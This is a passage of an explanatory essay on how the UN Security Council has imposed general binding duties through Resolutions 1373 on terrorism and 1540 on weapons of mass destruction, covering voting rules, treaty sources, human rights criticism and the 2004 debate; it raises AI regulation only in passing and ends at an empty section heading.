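# Law-making by the UN Security Council: Resolutions 1373 and 1540, and binding rules for AI

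## How the Security Council can bind states that did not agree

The United Nations Security Council is a body of fifteen states with primary responsibility for international peace and security. For most of its history, it gave orders about particular wars and governments. Since 2001, it has also used the same emergency powers a few times to impose standing duties on every state. Resolution 1373 obliges all states to act against terrorism, and Resolution 1540 obliges them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups and individuals. Lawyers call this legislating and have argued since then about whether the Council may do it. The Council began to discuss artificial intelligence in 2023, which raises the question of whether it could make binding rules for AI in the same way.

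International law normally gives no one the power to bind states that did not agree. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Custom, the other main source of international law, grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, but a state can escape a new customary rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming. Marschik (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that general legislation by the Council overrides this freedom to refuse new rules, as well as the legal equality of the states that make them. Talmon (2005) recalls in *The Security Council as World Legislature* that lawyers for a long time considered it settled that no international legislature existed.

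The exception comes from the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty of 1945, which nearly every state has joined. Under Article 25, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Each state therefore consented once, on joining, before anyone knew what the decisions would be. Most of the UN's 193 members have never served on the Council (Hurd 2014, *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law*). But the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* on South Africa's occupation of Namibia that a Council decision binds members that voted against it and members that had no vote. The Court accepted that Article 25 does not bind states outside the UN, though few states now are.

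### Fifteen seats, nine votes

Five states sit on the Council permanently: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and none of them may return immediately for a second. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour, including what the Charter calls the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, so each of the five has a veto. On procedural matters any nine votes will do. (Until 1965 the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes.)

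A permanent member can veto a resolution only by voting against it. Read literally, "concurring votes" would also let it block a resolution by abstaining, but the Council has not applied the phrase that way, and the International Court of Justice endorsed the Council's practice in 1971. A resolution can therefore pass while a permanent member abstains, and in principle while all five do. The elected members have some weight too, since seven of them can stop a text that every permanent member wants by withholding their votes. *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* (Wood and Sthoeger, 2022) records that in December 2014 a draft with binding terms for a final settlement between Israel and the Palestinians got only eight votes, one short of the nine it needed.

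A permanent member can also veto binding measures against itself. Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, which contains the voting rules, requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends ways to settle it peacefully under Chapter VI, but not when the Council votes on binding measures under Chapter VII.

### From a threat to a duty

Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The Council usually issues binding orders under Chapter VII, whose powers it can use only after making a finding under Article 39. It must find that a state has committed aggression, that someone has breached the peace, or that something threatens it.

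The useful category for general rules is the threat to the peace, which the Charter does not define. Hurd describes the finding of a threat as a political judgment that the Council makes at its own discretion, without implying that anyone has broken the law. Each finding also helps define the phrase for later use, so the Council's authority in effect grows whenever it treats a new kind of problem as a threat. Hurd's examples include the trade in small arms, drug trafficking and poorly regulated financial flows. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, which would seem to cover criminal law and border control, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which the finding allows the Council to take.

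Once it has found a threat, the Council may decide under Article 41 on measures short of armed force. The article lists examples, such as cutting economic relations or transport links, but the words "may include" leave the list open, and the Council has gone far beyond it. It has frozen individuals' assets, banned trade in the diamonds and timber that paid for particular wars, and created criminal courts.

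For one of those courts, an Article 41 decision replaced a state's consent. Lebanon's government signed an agreement with the UN for a tribunal to try the killers of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister, but domestic politics made ratification impossible. The Lebanese prime minister asked the Council to step in. By Resolution 1757 (2007), the Council decided that the provisions of the unratified agreement would enter into force eleven days later. Wood and Sthoeger treat this as a prime example of Chapter VII overriding the rule that a treaty needs a state's consent, although the head of government had asked for it.

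Article 25 requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 48, the Council can require action from all members or only some, and members must also act through the international agencies they belong to. The duty falls on states, so it normally reaches a bank or an airline through national law. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, notes that the Council often appears to try to bind individuals and armed groups directly, and leaves open whether it can.

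If a Council order conflicts with a treaty that a state has already signed, the state's obligations under the UN Charter prevail under Article 103. This rule applied to Libya in 1992, after investigators identified two Libyan officials as suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya refused to hand them over, citing its obligations under the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation. The Council ordered Libya to surrender them and imposed sanctions, and its order legally took priority over the Convention.

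In practice Libya held out for years. In 1998 the Organisation of African Unity threatened that its members would stop applying the sanctions unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a third country. The two governments agreed to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, and Libya then handed over the suspects. The Council relies on states to carry out its decisions, and Wood and Sthoeger regard that dependence as the most important limit on its powers.

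### Orders and requests

Many resolutions mix orders with requests, and the verb is the first thing to check in telling them apart. The Council creates a duty when it "decides" that states shall do something, but not when it "urges" or "invites" them to do it. Security Council Report places "calls upon" and "endorses" between the binding and non-binding verbs. Resolution 1803 (2008) on Iran, for example, tightened binding sanctions but only called on states to be vigilant about new public financing for trade with Iran.

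From around 1990 there were attempts to make the Council's intention easier to read. A resolution with binding provisions was supposed to carry three signs:

- an express finding under Article 39, for instance that a threat to the peace exists
- the phrase "acting under Chapter VII"
- the verb "decides" in the relevant paragraphs

The Council apparently first used the Chapter VII phrase in 1968, in a resolution on the white-minority regime in Southern Rhodesia. It had ordered a ceasefire in Palestine in 1948 without it. The phrase later became routine. Security Council Report's *October 2013 Monthly Forecast* (2013) found that 10 of the 37 resolutions of 1990 (27 per cent) came under Chapter VII, and that 32 of the 53 resolutions of 2012 (60 per cent) referred to it. These percentages are a poor measure of how many duties the Council creates, because a resolution can cite Chapter VII and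 contain only requests.

The phrase "calls upon" causes most of the uncertainty about whether a provision is binding. The Council normally uses it for appeals that states are free to ignore. Yet in Resolution 276 (1970) it called upon all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa that were inconsistent with the illegality of its presence in Namibia, and the International Court of Justice held that UN members had to comply. The Court weighed the wording together with the discussions that led to the resolution, the Charter provisions that the Council had invoked and any other circumstances that helped establish its legal effect. It also held that Article 25 covers Council decisions outside Chapter VII. France and the United Kingdom rejected this second holding because, in their view, the Council can bind all members only after a finding under Article 39.

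States still disagree about which resolutions are binding. In Resolution 2728 of March 2024, the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza without citing Chapter VII. The United States called the text non-binding. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) lists China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen among the states that affirmed its binding force. Only the Council can interpret its resolutions authoritatively, so disagreements among its own members are hard to settle. A drafter who wants a duty that nobody can plausibly deny has good reason to include all three signs.

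### What makes a resolution legislative

An order can bind every state and still concern a single case. Resolution 1718 (2006) obliged all states to stop supplying North Korea with heavy weapons and luxury goods, to pressure that country into changing its behaviour. The Council can lift such sanctions when the behaviour changes, as it did for Libya after the country handed over the Lockerbie suspects.

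A legislative resolution is binding, general (it addresses all states), abstract (it covers a type of conduct wherever it occurs, rather than one country or conflict) and indefinite (it has no end date).

Hou (2022), in *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, sets stricter versions of the first three. For Hou, a resolution is binding in the required sense only if the Council cites Chapter VII and uses the word "decides". The states that must act and the people they must act against must each form an open class. Resolution 1540 passes this test because all states must refrain from supporting any non-state actor that seeks the weapons in question. Resolution 1267 (1999) obliged all states to freeze the Taliban's funds, but a Council committee kept a list of the targets, so Hou classes it as binding but not legislative.

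By these standards, the Council began legislating in 2001. During the 1990s it had marked out the border between Iraq and Kuwait, taken over the administration of Kosovo and East Timor, and set up war crimes tribunals. Marschik argues that each of these steps responded to a conflict in a particular territory. Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, was not limited in this way. Musmeci (2023) describes most of its operative paragraphs as general measures imposed on all states. Szasz noted the change at the time in a short article titled *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002).

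Speed is a large part of the attraction of making law by resolution. In *The Security Council as World Legislator*, a report on a 2004 panel discussion, Chesterman gives the example of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states spent twelve years negotiating.

The resolutions that scholars usually discuss under this heading are few, and each passed with all fifteen votes.

| Resolution | Year | Subject | Vote (for–against) | Doubt about the label |
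|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1373 | 2001 | Terrorism and its financing | 15–0 | Little |
| 1422 | 2002 | Shielding some peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court | 15–0 | Covered twelve months only |
| 1540 | 2004 | Keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors | 15–0 | Little |
| 1624 | 2005 | Incitement to terrorism | 15–0 | "Calls upon" states; does not cite Chapter VII |
| 2178 | 2014 | Foreign terrorist fighters | 15–0 | Builds on Resolution 1373 |
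| 2396 | 2017 | Returning fighters and airline passenger data | 15–0 | Builds on Resolutions 1373 and 2178 |

Wang traces the Council's supposed legislative role to only three resolutions, 1373, 1540 and 1422, and holds that the Council has largely refrained from legislating over the past decade. Resolution 1422 is a poor fit if legislation has to be indefinite, since it expired after a year unless the Council renewed it. Others see much more law-making after 2004. McKeever (2021) put "(a lot of) new law" in the subtitle of *Revisiting Security Council action on terrorism*. Wood and Sthoeger use the negotiation of Resolution 2396, in 2017, as an example when they discuss the Council's "legislative" decisions.

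Part of this disagreement is about whether legislation must contain something new. Resolutions 2178 and 2396 extend duties that states already had under Resolution 1373, so a scholar who requires novelty can read them as elaborating on that resolution. Hou does not think novelty matters, and would call a resolution legislative even if it repeated the wording of an earlier one.

Wood and Sthoeger include Resolution 1624 among the measures by which the Council added to states' obligations on terrorism, but it does not refer to Chapter VII, and its demands on states do not use the word "decides". Under Hou's test it can only be "soft legislation", a separate category for resolutions that influence what states do without binding them.

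Hou's own list includes the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. It is not clear why, since each dealt with a particular conflict and Hou's criteria exclude the Taliban sanctions for having a specific target. If the four criteria are applied strictly, only Resolutions 1373, 1540, 2178 and 2396 qualify. The Council adopted these resolutions under Chapter VII, addressed their main duties to every state and set no date for those duties to end.

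## Resolution 1373: counter-terrorism duties for every state

The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1368, which treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace but only called on states to do more against terrorism. Sixteen days later, in Resolution 1373, the Council ordered them to act.

### From draft to vote in two days

The United States drafted the resolution. President George W. Bush had signed an executive order against terrorist financing on 23 September, and John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the UN, later said that the resolution built on that order. In *A Quest for Legitimacy*, Ahrnens (2007) concludes that the United States used its place on the Council to make some of its domestic rules universal. Other provisions came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that few states had yet joined.

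The United States showed the draft to the other four permanent members on 26 September and consulted all Council members the next day. Reportedly, none of them changed the wording. Governments outside the Council had no say. According to *Law-Making by the Security Council in Areas of Counter-Terrorism* (Mirzaei Yengejeh, 2016), even the Council members' representatives had little time to consult their capitals.

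The UN Security Council met on Friday 28 September from 9.55 p.m. to 10 p.m., according to the official record of its *4385th meeting* (2001). A United Nations press release, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), gives a later time and a length of only three minutes. All fifteen members voted in favour by a show of hands. None made a statement before or after the vote, whereas every member had spoken when the Council adopted Resolution 1368.

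The *Financial Times* later reported that diplomats who drafted the text admitted they had not considered all its possible consequences. Mistakes in the resolution are hard to correct because it has no end date and any permanent member could veto a new resolution repealing it. Ahrnens calls this the "reverse veto", a term he takes from the lawyer David Caron.

Other governments first discussed the resolution the following Monday, when the General Assembly opened a debate on terrorism. Powell, in *The United Nations Security Council, terrorism and the rule of law*, finds that many praised it as an administrative measure or a framework and assumed that the Assembly would still write the main treaty. Within weeks, some saw it differently. In the October debate on the Council's annual report, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Official Records*, Bernd Niehaus of Costa Rica said that the Council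 had, for the first time in history, legislated for the rest of the international community.

Powell describes this debate as the start of resistance to the resolution, but the resistance was limited. In January 2002, 23 states outside the Council asked to speak at an open meeting on the resolution, and Ahrnens found that none of them expressed regret about what the Council had done. The Rio Group, a Latin American bloc that included Costa Rica, called the resolution necessary and within the Council's competence. Some lawyers argued that it exceeded the Council's powers.

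### Eleven orders and seven requests

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* has nine operative paragraphs, and the binding duties on states are all in the first two. Paragraph 1 deals with terrorist financing, and paragraph 2 covers almost everything else a government might do about terrorism.

| Paragraph | What states are to do | Verb | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts | Decides | Binding |
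| 1(b) | Make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorist acts | Decides | Binding |
| 1(c) | Freeze the assets of terrorists and their helpers without delay | Decides | Binding |
| 1(d) | Forbid anyone to make funds or financial services available to them | Decides | Binding |
| 2(a) | Give terrorists no support; suppress recruitment and cut off weapons | Decides | Binding |
| 2(b) | Take the steps necessary to prevent attacks, including by warning other states | Decides | Binding |
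| 2(c) | Deny safe haven | Decides | Binding |
| 2(d) | Stop terrorists from using their territory against other states | Decides | Binding |
| 2(e) | Bring terrorists to justice; make terrorist acts serious crimes | Decides | Binding |
| 2(f) | Help one another with criminal investigations and proceedings | Decides | Binding |
| 2(g) | Control borders and the issue of identity and travel documents | Decides | Binding |
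| 3(a)–(c) | Exchange information and cooperate | Calls upon | Request |
| 3(d)–(e) | Join and carry out the terrorism treaties | Calls upon | Request |
| 3(f)–(g) | Screen asylum seekers; prevent abuse of refugee status | Calls upon | Request |
| 6 | Report within 90 days on the steps taken | Calls upon | Request |

The Council notes links between terrorism and organised crime in paragraph 4 and declares terrorism contrary to the purposes of the UN in paragraph 5, but neither paragraph contains instructions to states. In paragraph 6 the Council creates the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and in paragraph 7 it tells the committee to draw up a work programme within 30 days. The Council then expresses its determination to see the resolution carried out and keeps the matter on its agenda.

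Ahrnens counts 18 directives to states, 11 of them binding. The count excludes the request for a report, due on 27 December 2001. Grodin, in *Making the World Safe for Democracy*, treats the report as compulsory, and many governments may have felt that it was. But in the same sentence, the Council "decides" to create the committee and "calls upon" states to report, so the difference in wording looks deliberate.

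Paragraph 1(b) requires each state to make it a crime to wilfully give or collect money, either intending it to pay for terrorist acts or knowing that it will. The law must cover the state's own nationals and anyone on its territory.

The duty to freeze assets is wider. As Mirzaei Yengejeh points out, each state has to identify the targets itself, without a Council list like the one behind the Taliban sanctions. The freeze covers all the funds of a person who commits, attempts or facilitates a terrorist act, including money unconnected to terrorism. It also covers companies the person controls and people acting on the person's behalf. The Council did not specify how much evidence a government needs, how a target can challenge the freeze, or how much money the target may keep for food and rent.

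Several duties in paragraph 2 are open-ended enough to support claims that have little to do with criminal law. In 2002 President Vladimir Putin wrote to the Council that Russia might have to use force in self-defence because Georgia was violating Resolution 1373. According to Ahrnens, Russia and the United States hold that a state's failure to comply with the resolution can justify using force against it in self-defence. China said that only the Counter-Terrorism Committee could judge compliance.

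The duty to deny safe haven also proved awkward for the United States, the resolution's sponsor. Cuba and Venezuela wanted it to extradite Luis Posada Carriles, an opponent of Fidel Castro whom they suspected of the 1976 bombing of a Cuban airliner that killed 73 people. American authorities held Posada on immigration charges but did not designate him a terrorist. They were unwilling to send him to two hostile governments that he said might torture him. Cuba and Venezuela raised the case repeatedly in the Council's debates on terrorism. Posada died in Florida in 2018.

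### What the Council took from the 1999 convention

States had already negotiated many of the rules on financing. According to a US Congress document, these rules originated in a French-led initiative of the Group of Eight, which prompted the General Assembly to commission a treaty in 1998. The Assembly adopted the *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* in 1999. It needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, and by late September 2001 it had four. The United States had signed but not ratified it. By copying parts of the convention into a resolution, the Council could bind every UN member at once, including those that would never have joined the convention.

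Paragraph 1(b) of the resolution takes the wording of the offence from Article 2 of the convention, including the phrase "by any means, directly or indirectly". Paragraph 2(f) repeats the first clause of Article 12, which requires states to give each other "the greatest measure of assistance" in criminal cases.

The Council's important change was to replace the convention's description of the acts that nobody may finance with the phrase "terrorist acts". The convention describes two kinds of act. The first is offences under nine existing treaties, on matters such as hijacking, hostage-taking and bombings. The second is any act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians, or others not fighting in an armed conflict, in order to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation to do something.

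The resolution goes further than the convention, but Mirzaei Yengejeh overstates the contrast by arguing that the resolution covers the financing of all terrorism while the convention covers only acts that other treaties already prohibit. The convention's second category does not depend on any other treaty. Most of the convention does not apply to a purely domestic case, in which the offence took place in one state, the suspect is a national of that state and is present there, and no other state has jurisdiction. The resolution has no such exception. The convention's freezing rule is also narrower, because it covers only money used or set aside for an offence, and the proceeds, rather than everything a suspect owns.

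The Council also left out most of the clauses that protect suspects, third parties and the states themselves:

- Article 17 guarantees fair treatment, including rights under international human rights law, to anyone in custody or facing proceedings.
- Article 9 lets a detained foreigner contact and receive visits from a representative of the foreigner's own state.
- Under Article 15, a state may refuse extradition or legal help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the real purpose is to punish someone for race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion.
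- Article 8 protects the rights of third parties who acted in good faith when a state freezes or confiscates funds.
- Article 12 bars a state from using evidence it receives for other purposes without the sender's consent.
- Article 2 lets a state exclude any of the nine treaties that it has not joined, and Article 27 lets it leave the convention on a year's notice.

The last omission matters most for consent, because a state can withdraw from the convention but not from the resolution while it remains in the UN. Mirzaei Yengejeh goes further, arguing that by dropping the exclusion clause, the Council bound all states to commitments under the nine treaties whether or not they had joined them. That is doubtful, since the resolution does not incorporate those treaties, and paragraph 3 only calls on states to join the relevant ones.

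The effect of the missing protections on individuals is less clear. States were still bound by their human rights treaties after September 2001, but the UN Charter prevails over those treaties in a conflict, and nothing in the resolution's binding paragraphs rules out a conflict. A careful government could avoid one by reading the resolution in light of the convention, which calls for "the greatest measure of assistance" but expressly allows states to refuse requests that amount to persecution. The phrase therefore need not require states to help regardless of the motive for a request, and the Council did not indicate that it meant something harsher.

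The Council left out a good deal of the convention's practical detail, so not every change made the text stricter. Under the convention, states must cooperate through measures requiring banks to identify customers and report suspicious transactions, must make it possible to hold companies liable, and may not use bank secrecy as a reason to refuse legal help. But paragraph 2(a) of the resolution covers the supply of weapons, while the convention covers only funds. The encyclopaedia article *Terrorist Financing Convention* notes that the International Court of Justice confirmed this limit on the convention in a case between Ukraine and Russia, holding that it does not cover the supply of weapons.

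Resolution 1373 continued to apply after the convention entered into force on 10 April 2002. That makes it harder to defend the copying as a stopgap, meant to provide a binding ban on terrorist financing until the convention was ready, even though the Council also called on states to join the convention. Mirzaei Yengejeh finds the result confusing because two sets of rules cover the same subject but define what they prohibit differently.

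### Terrorism without a definition

Paragraph 2(e) requires every state to make terrorist acts serious crimes, with punishments that reflect their seriousness, but the resolution does not define a terrorist act. There was no agreed general definition of terrorism for the Council to borrow. The General Assembly had been arguing about the subject since 1972, and states disagreed mainly over whether a definition should cover national liberation movements and others fighting foreign occupation. They got around this disagreement by writing separate treaties on particular crimes.

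According to Eric Rosand, a US State Department official whom Grodin cites, the sponsors left out definitions to avoid a long and divisive debate. The resolution probably could not have passed in two days otherwise. The omission may also partly explain its warm reception, since every government could support it while keeping its own idea of who the terrorists were.

Syria used that freedom when it based its report to the Counter-Terrorism Committee on a 1998 Arab convention that distinguishes terrorism from legitimate struggle against foreign occupation. The African Union, many of whose members had fought for independence, likewise objected to confusing terrorists with peoples fighting for independence. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar and a leading critic of the resolution, found that national definitions came to reflect each government's political programme.

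The committee declined to define terrorism. Its first chairman, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, said that this was not its job, and that if necessary it would treat an act as terrorism when all fifteen members agreed that it was. This may have been a sensible limit for a committee with no mandate to write criminal law, but it was of little use to national legislators, who need to know in advance what the offence is. Switzerland made a related point in the Council in 2004, arguing that criminal law has to be clear and precise.

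The Council came closest to a definition that October, after attackers killed more than 300 civilians at a school in Beslan, Russia. Russia proposed what became Resolution 1566, which all fifteen members supported. Its third paragraph describes criminal acts that nothing can justify, using three elements:

- the intention to cause death or serious injury, or the taking of hostages
- the purpose of spreading terror, intimidating a population, or compelling a government or an international organisation to act or refrain from acting
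- conduct that is already an offence under the international treaties on terrorism

If all three must be present, the description is fairly narrow and would exclude ordinary sabotage, most riots and all peaceful dissent. But the Council did not order states to bring their criminal laws into line with it, so although they had been bound to punish terrorism since 2001, they could choose whether to use this description of it. Brazil, which voted for the resolution, said that the paragraph was compromise language with a political message and not an attempt to define terrorism. Ahrnens similarly finds that Resolution 1566 created no legal obligations for the UN membership as a whole, even though the Council adopted it under Chapter VII.

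### New laws at home

Some governments acted within days. On 2 October 2001, Canada issued regulations that made it possible to freeze the property of suspected terrorists. The title of the regulations named the UN resolutions. By 2012, Human Rights Watch had counted more than 140 countries that had passed or revised counter-terrorism laws since the September 11 attacks.

The resolution alone does not explain that number. Many states would have legislated anyway, out of fear or because the United States wanted them to, and others were responding to attacks on their own territory. States also faced pressure from outside the UN. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, issued its own recommendations on terrorist financing in October 2001. The European Union began to write counter-terrorism clauses into its agreements with other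 countries, and its standard clause required full implementation of Resolution 1373. Mirzaei Yengejeh credits the Council's resolutions with some incremental success in promoting international standards, which is probably a fair estimate of the effect that can be attributed to them.

After gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008, for example, India's parliament amended the country's main security law and cited Resolution 1373 in the preamble. The amendment allowed courts to extend detention before charge to a maximum of 180 days and made bail harder to get. The resolution requires neither measure, but parliament could cite it as an international obligation.

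In Britain, ministers implemented the resolution through an order made under a 1946 statute for carrying out Council decisions, without a full act of parliament. The order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. In January 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the order in the *Ahmed* case, which Powell cites among the challenges to asset-freezing lists. It reasoned that the resolution requires states to freeze the assets of people who commit or facilitate terrorist acts, and that freezing assets on suspicion alone went further than the 1946 statute allowed.

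The judgment did not affect the resolution itself. Parliament passed emergency legislation within two weeks to keep the freezes in place, and later that year replaced it with a permanent act that set a stricter test for freezes lasting more than 30 days. A national court and parliament thus supplied some of the protections that the Council had left out. In a country with weaker courts, people may not get these protections.

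### Human rights criticism and the Council's replies

Grodin notes that Resolution 1373 mentions human rights only in non-binding language. The one express reference is in paragraph 3(f), on asylum seekers. At first the Counter-Terrorism Committee did not want to examine human rights, and governments including Ireland, Norway and Peru pressed it to do so in open meetings.

In 2005 the UN Commission on Human Rights created the post of special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, an independent expert who investigates and reports but cannot give orders. In his first annual report, the first holder, the Finnish lawyer Martin Scheinin, warned that calling for action against terrorism without defining it leaves each state to choose a meaning, which invites both accidental and deliberate abuse. He recommended the three elements of Resolution 1566 as a test and insisted that conduct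 must meet all three to count as terrorism. His reading gave the paragraph containing those elements a practical use that Brazil had said it lacked, though states remained free to ignore it.

Scheinin later objected to the use of Chapter VII as well as the drafting. In 2010 he argued that, whatever had justified Resolution 1373 in September 2001, continuing to apply it nine years later was no longer a proper response to a specific threat to the peace. He recommended that the Council replace it, along with the Taliban and al-Qaeda sanctions and Resolution 1624, with a single resolution outside Chapter VII. The Council did not do so. In 2018 Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the second person to hold the post after him, criticised the Council for adding new duties while "terrorism" remained undefined.

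The Council responded to the criticism in other ways. In Resolution 1456 of January 2003, a declaration by foreign ministers, it stated that measures against terrorism must comply with international law, in particular human rights, refugee and humanitarian law. It has repeated versions of this statement in most of its major terrorism resolutions since, including those on foreign fighters. The committee's attitude also changed, and its staff came to include human rights specialists.

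Defenders of the resolution can point out that these clauses confirm duties states already had. The clauses also make it hard for a government to claim that the Council ordered it to violate human rights, which answers much of the worry about the Charter overriding other treaties. But Resolution 1456 does not cite Chapter VII, and its human rights sentence uses "must" where the Council would normally write "decides". A government that fails to freeze a suspect's assets breaches a Council order, but if it freezes the wrong person's assets and offers no hearing, any remedy has to come from its own courts and any human rights treaties it has joined.

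## Resolution 1540: keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors

Resolution 1373 already required states to cut off the supply of weapons to terrorists, but only in a few words of paragraph 2(a). In April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which deals specifically with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It requires every state to refuse to help private groups and individuals obtain such weapons, to pass laws forbidding them to have any, and to control the materials used to make such weapons. The negotiations took seven months, compared with two days for Resolution 1373 in 2001. Before the vote, 51 states spoke in an open debate, so governments' views on the Council making law for them were on record in advance, which had not been the case in 2001.

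### A gap in the weapons treaties

Three treaties cover these weapons: the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 on nuclear weapons, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that states wrote them mainly to stop weapons from spreading to other states. Article VII of the chemical convention does oblige each party to pass criminal laws against private acquisition and use, and the biological convention contains a similar but less detailed duty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no equivalent. None of the three binds states that have not joined, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

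The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but according to Ahlström, the international agenda on weapons of mass destruction did not include non-state actors until after September 2001.

Then, in 2003, the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan came to light. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, had sold uranium-enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through middlemen in several countries. Governments now had to worry about private sellers as well as private buyers. That October, Western governments diverted a German-owned ship to Italy and found centrifuge parts. A Malaysian company had made the parts, and the network was sending them to Libya through Dubai. Whether anyone in such a chain had committed a crime depended largely on the law of each country along the route, and Malaysia had no comprehensive export-control law until 2010.

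Exporting states had already tightened their own rules through informal clubs such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which nuclear goods need an export licence. The clubs could act quickly but had few members. Amending the treaties would have reached more states but could have taken years of negotiation.

Pakistan argued that the gap was small because existing treaties already required most of the necessary legislation. This argument was reasonable for chemical and biological weapons but much weaker for nuclear weapons, which the Khan network dealt in.

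### Seven months of talks, mostly among five states

In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution calling on all UN members to make proliferation a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on their own territory. Most of the final resolution follows from these three requests. The United States circulated a draft among the permanent members from December, according to *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a web page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

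Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how these talks changed the text from an initiative mainly about counter-proliferation into a more focused code of conduct that all five could accept. China later disclosed that, at its request, the sponsors had deleted a reference to interdiction, the stopping and searching of suspect shipments. The United States had started a group for that purpose, the Proliferation Security Initiative, in May 2003.

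Gunter Pleuger, the German ambassador, was the Council's president for April 2004. On 2 April he told reporters that the permanent members had been working on the draft for five or six months and that the first informal consultations would take place the following Thursday. He said the elected members would need time to consult their capitals because the draft called for a lot of new legislation by states. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President* (2004), he then described the draft as the first major step towards having the Council legislate for the rest of the UN's membership. When a reporter brought up Resolution 1373, Pleuger replied that it had been the first step and that the new text would go into more detail.

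The remark is still cited, including in the first footnote of an article Wang wrote two decades later. Pleuger was explaining why states outside the Council ought to have a say, though the remark is easy to read as a boast. He also expected the Council to do more and more work of this kind.

The sponsors met the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, on 6 April. Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland asked for an open debate. The Council held one on 22 April, a week after the sponsors issued a revised draft.

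### The open debate of 22 April

Nearly all the speakers wanted to keep these weapons away from terrorists, and many agreed that the law had a gap. They disagreed about whether the Council should fill it. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Pakistan objected that the Council might have no right to prescribe legislation to states. Iran denied outright that the Charter let the Council act as a global legislature, and Indonesia agreed.

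In the afternoon, as recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), Egypt also denied that the Council had legislative authority. Its practical objection was that the Council was used to immediate and temporary problems, while weapons control called for permanent arrangements that states had worked out carefully. Nepal warned against turning the Council into a world legislature, administration and court at once. Mexico worried about the precedent for other new issues on the world agenda.

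India questioned the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. The Council proposed both to define the rules and to supervise them, and India asked who would monitor the monitors. It also argued that the reporting required by the earlier resolutions on terrorism had produced repetitive paperwork and bureaucracy without comparable practical results.

Other governments disliked the method but were willing to accept it in an emergency. Switzerland said that such duties belonged in treaties, and that the Council could legislate only in exceptional circumstances and to meet an urgent need. South Korea took a similar position. Algeria held that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but wanted it to act this once because no binding rules existed. Wang counts all three, together with Iran, Egypt and four others, among the states that questioned the Council's mandate. This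 is fair, but Switzerland's wish to limit the Council's use of legislative power was very different from Iran's denial that the Council had that power.

Britain replied that only the Council could act with enough speed and authority. Nobody knew how long a treaty would take, how much it would cover or whether states would agree on one. Wang reads the British statement as a denial that the resolution was legislation. Spain, which also sponsored the resolution, said openly that the Council was legislating for the entire international community. It therefore preferred that the Council act by consensus and after consulting non-members.

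Several governments feared that a resolution under Chapter VII would be used to justify another use of force. The debate took place thirteen months after the invasion of Iraq, which the United States and Britain had justified partly by earlier Council resolutions on Iraqi weapons. Cuba noted that American officials had accused it of biological weapons research, and argued that some power might treat the text as advance permission to attack or to board ships. Pakistan objected to the phrase "combat by all means".

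Brazil suggested leaving Chapter VII out, since Article 25 of the Charter would make the resolution binding anyway. Failing that, it could accept a reference to Chapter VII that covered only the first three paragraphs. The Non-Aligned Movement also wanted to leave Chapter VII out. France and Britain could hardly accept Brazil's reading of Article 25, which they had rejected since the Namibia case. Spain said it wanted Chapter VII so that the resolution would be unequivocally binding.

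The sponsors responded to fears about the use of force with assurances. Britain said that the draft did not authorise enforcement against states, or against non-state actors in another country's territory, and that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. The United States said that the draft was "not about enforcement". The resolution itself contains no such statement, but the assurances have some legal value as part of the discussions that led to the text. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a briefing paper from the British research institute Chatham House, also concluded that the resolution did not authorise force.

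Many speakers complained that the five permanent members, which all have nuclear weapons, were telling other states to prevent their spread. South Africa, Namibia and the Non-Aligned Movement argued that terrorists could not steal weapons that no longer existed. Britain replied that disarmament mattered but that adding too many issues would risk deadlock. Spain said more bluntly that no wording in this resolution would make the states with such weapons disarm faster.

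### What changed before the vote

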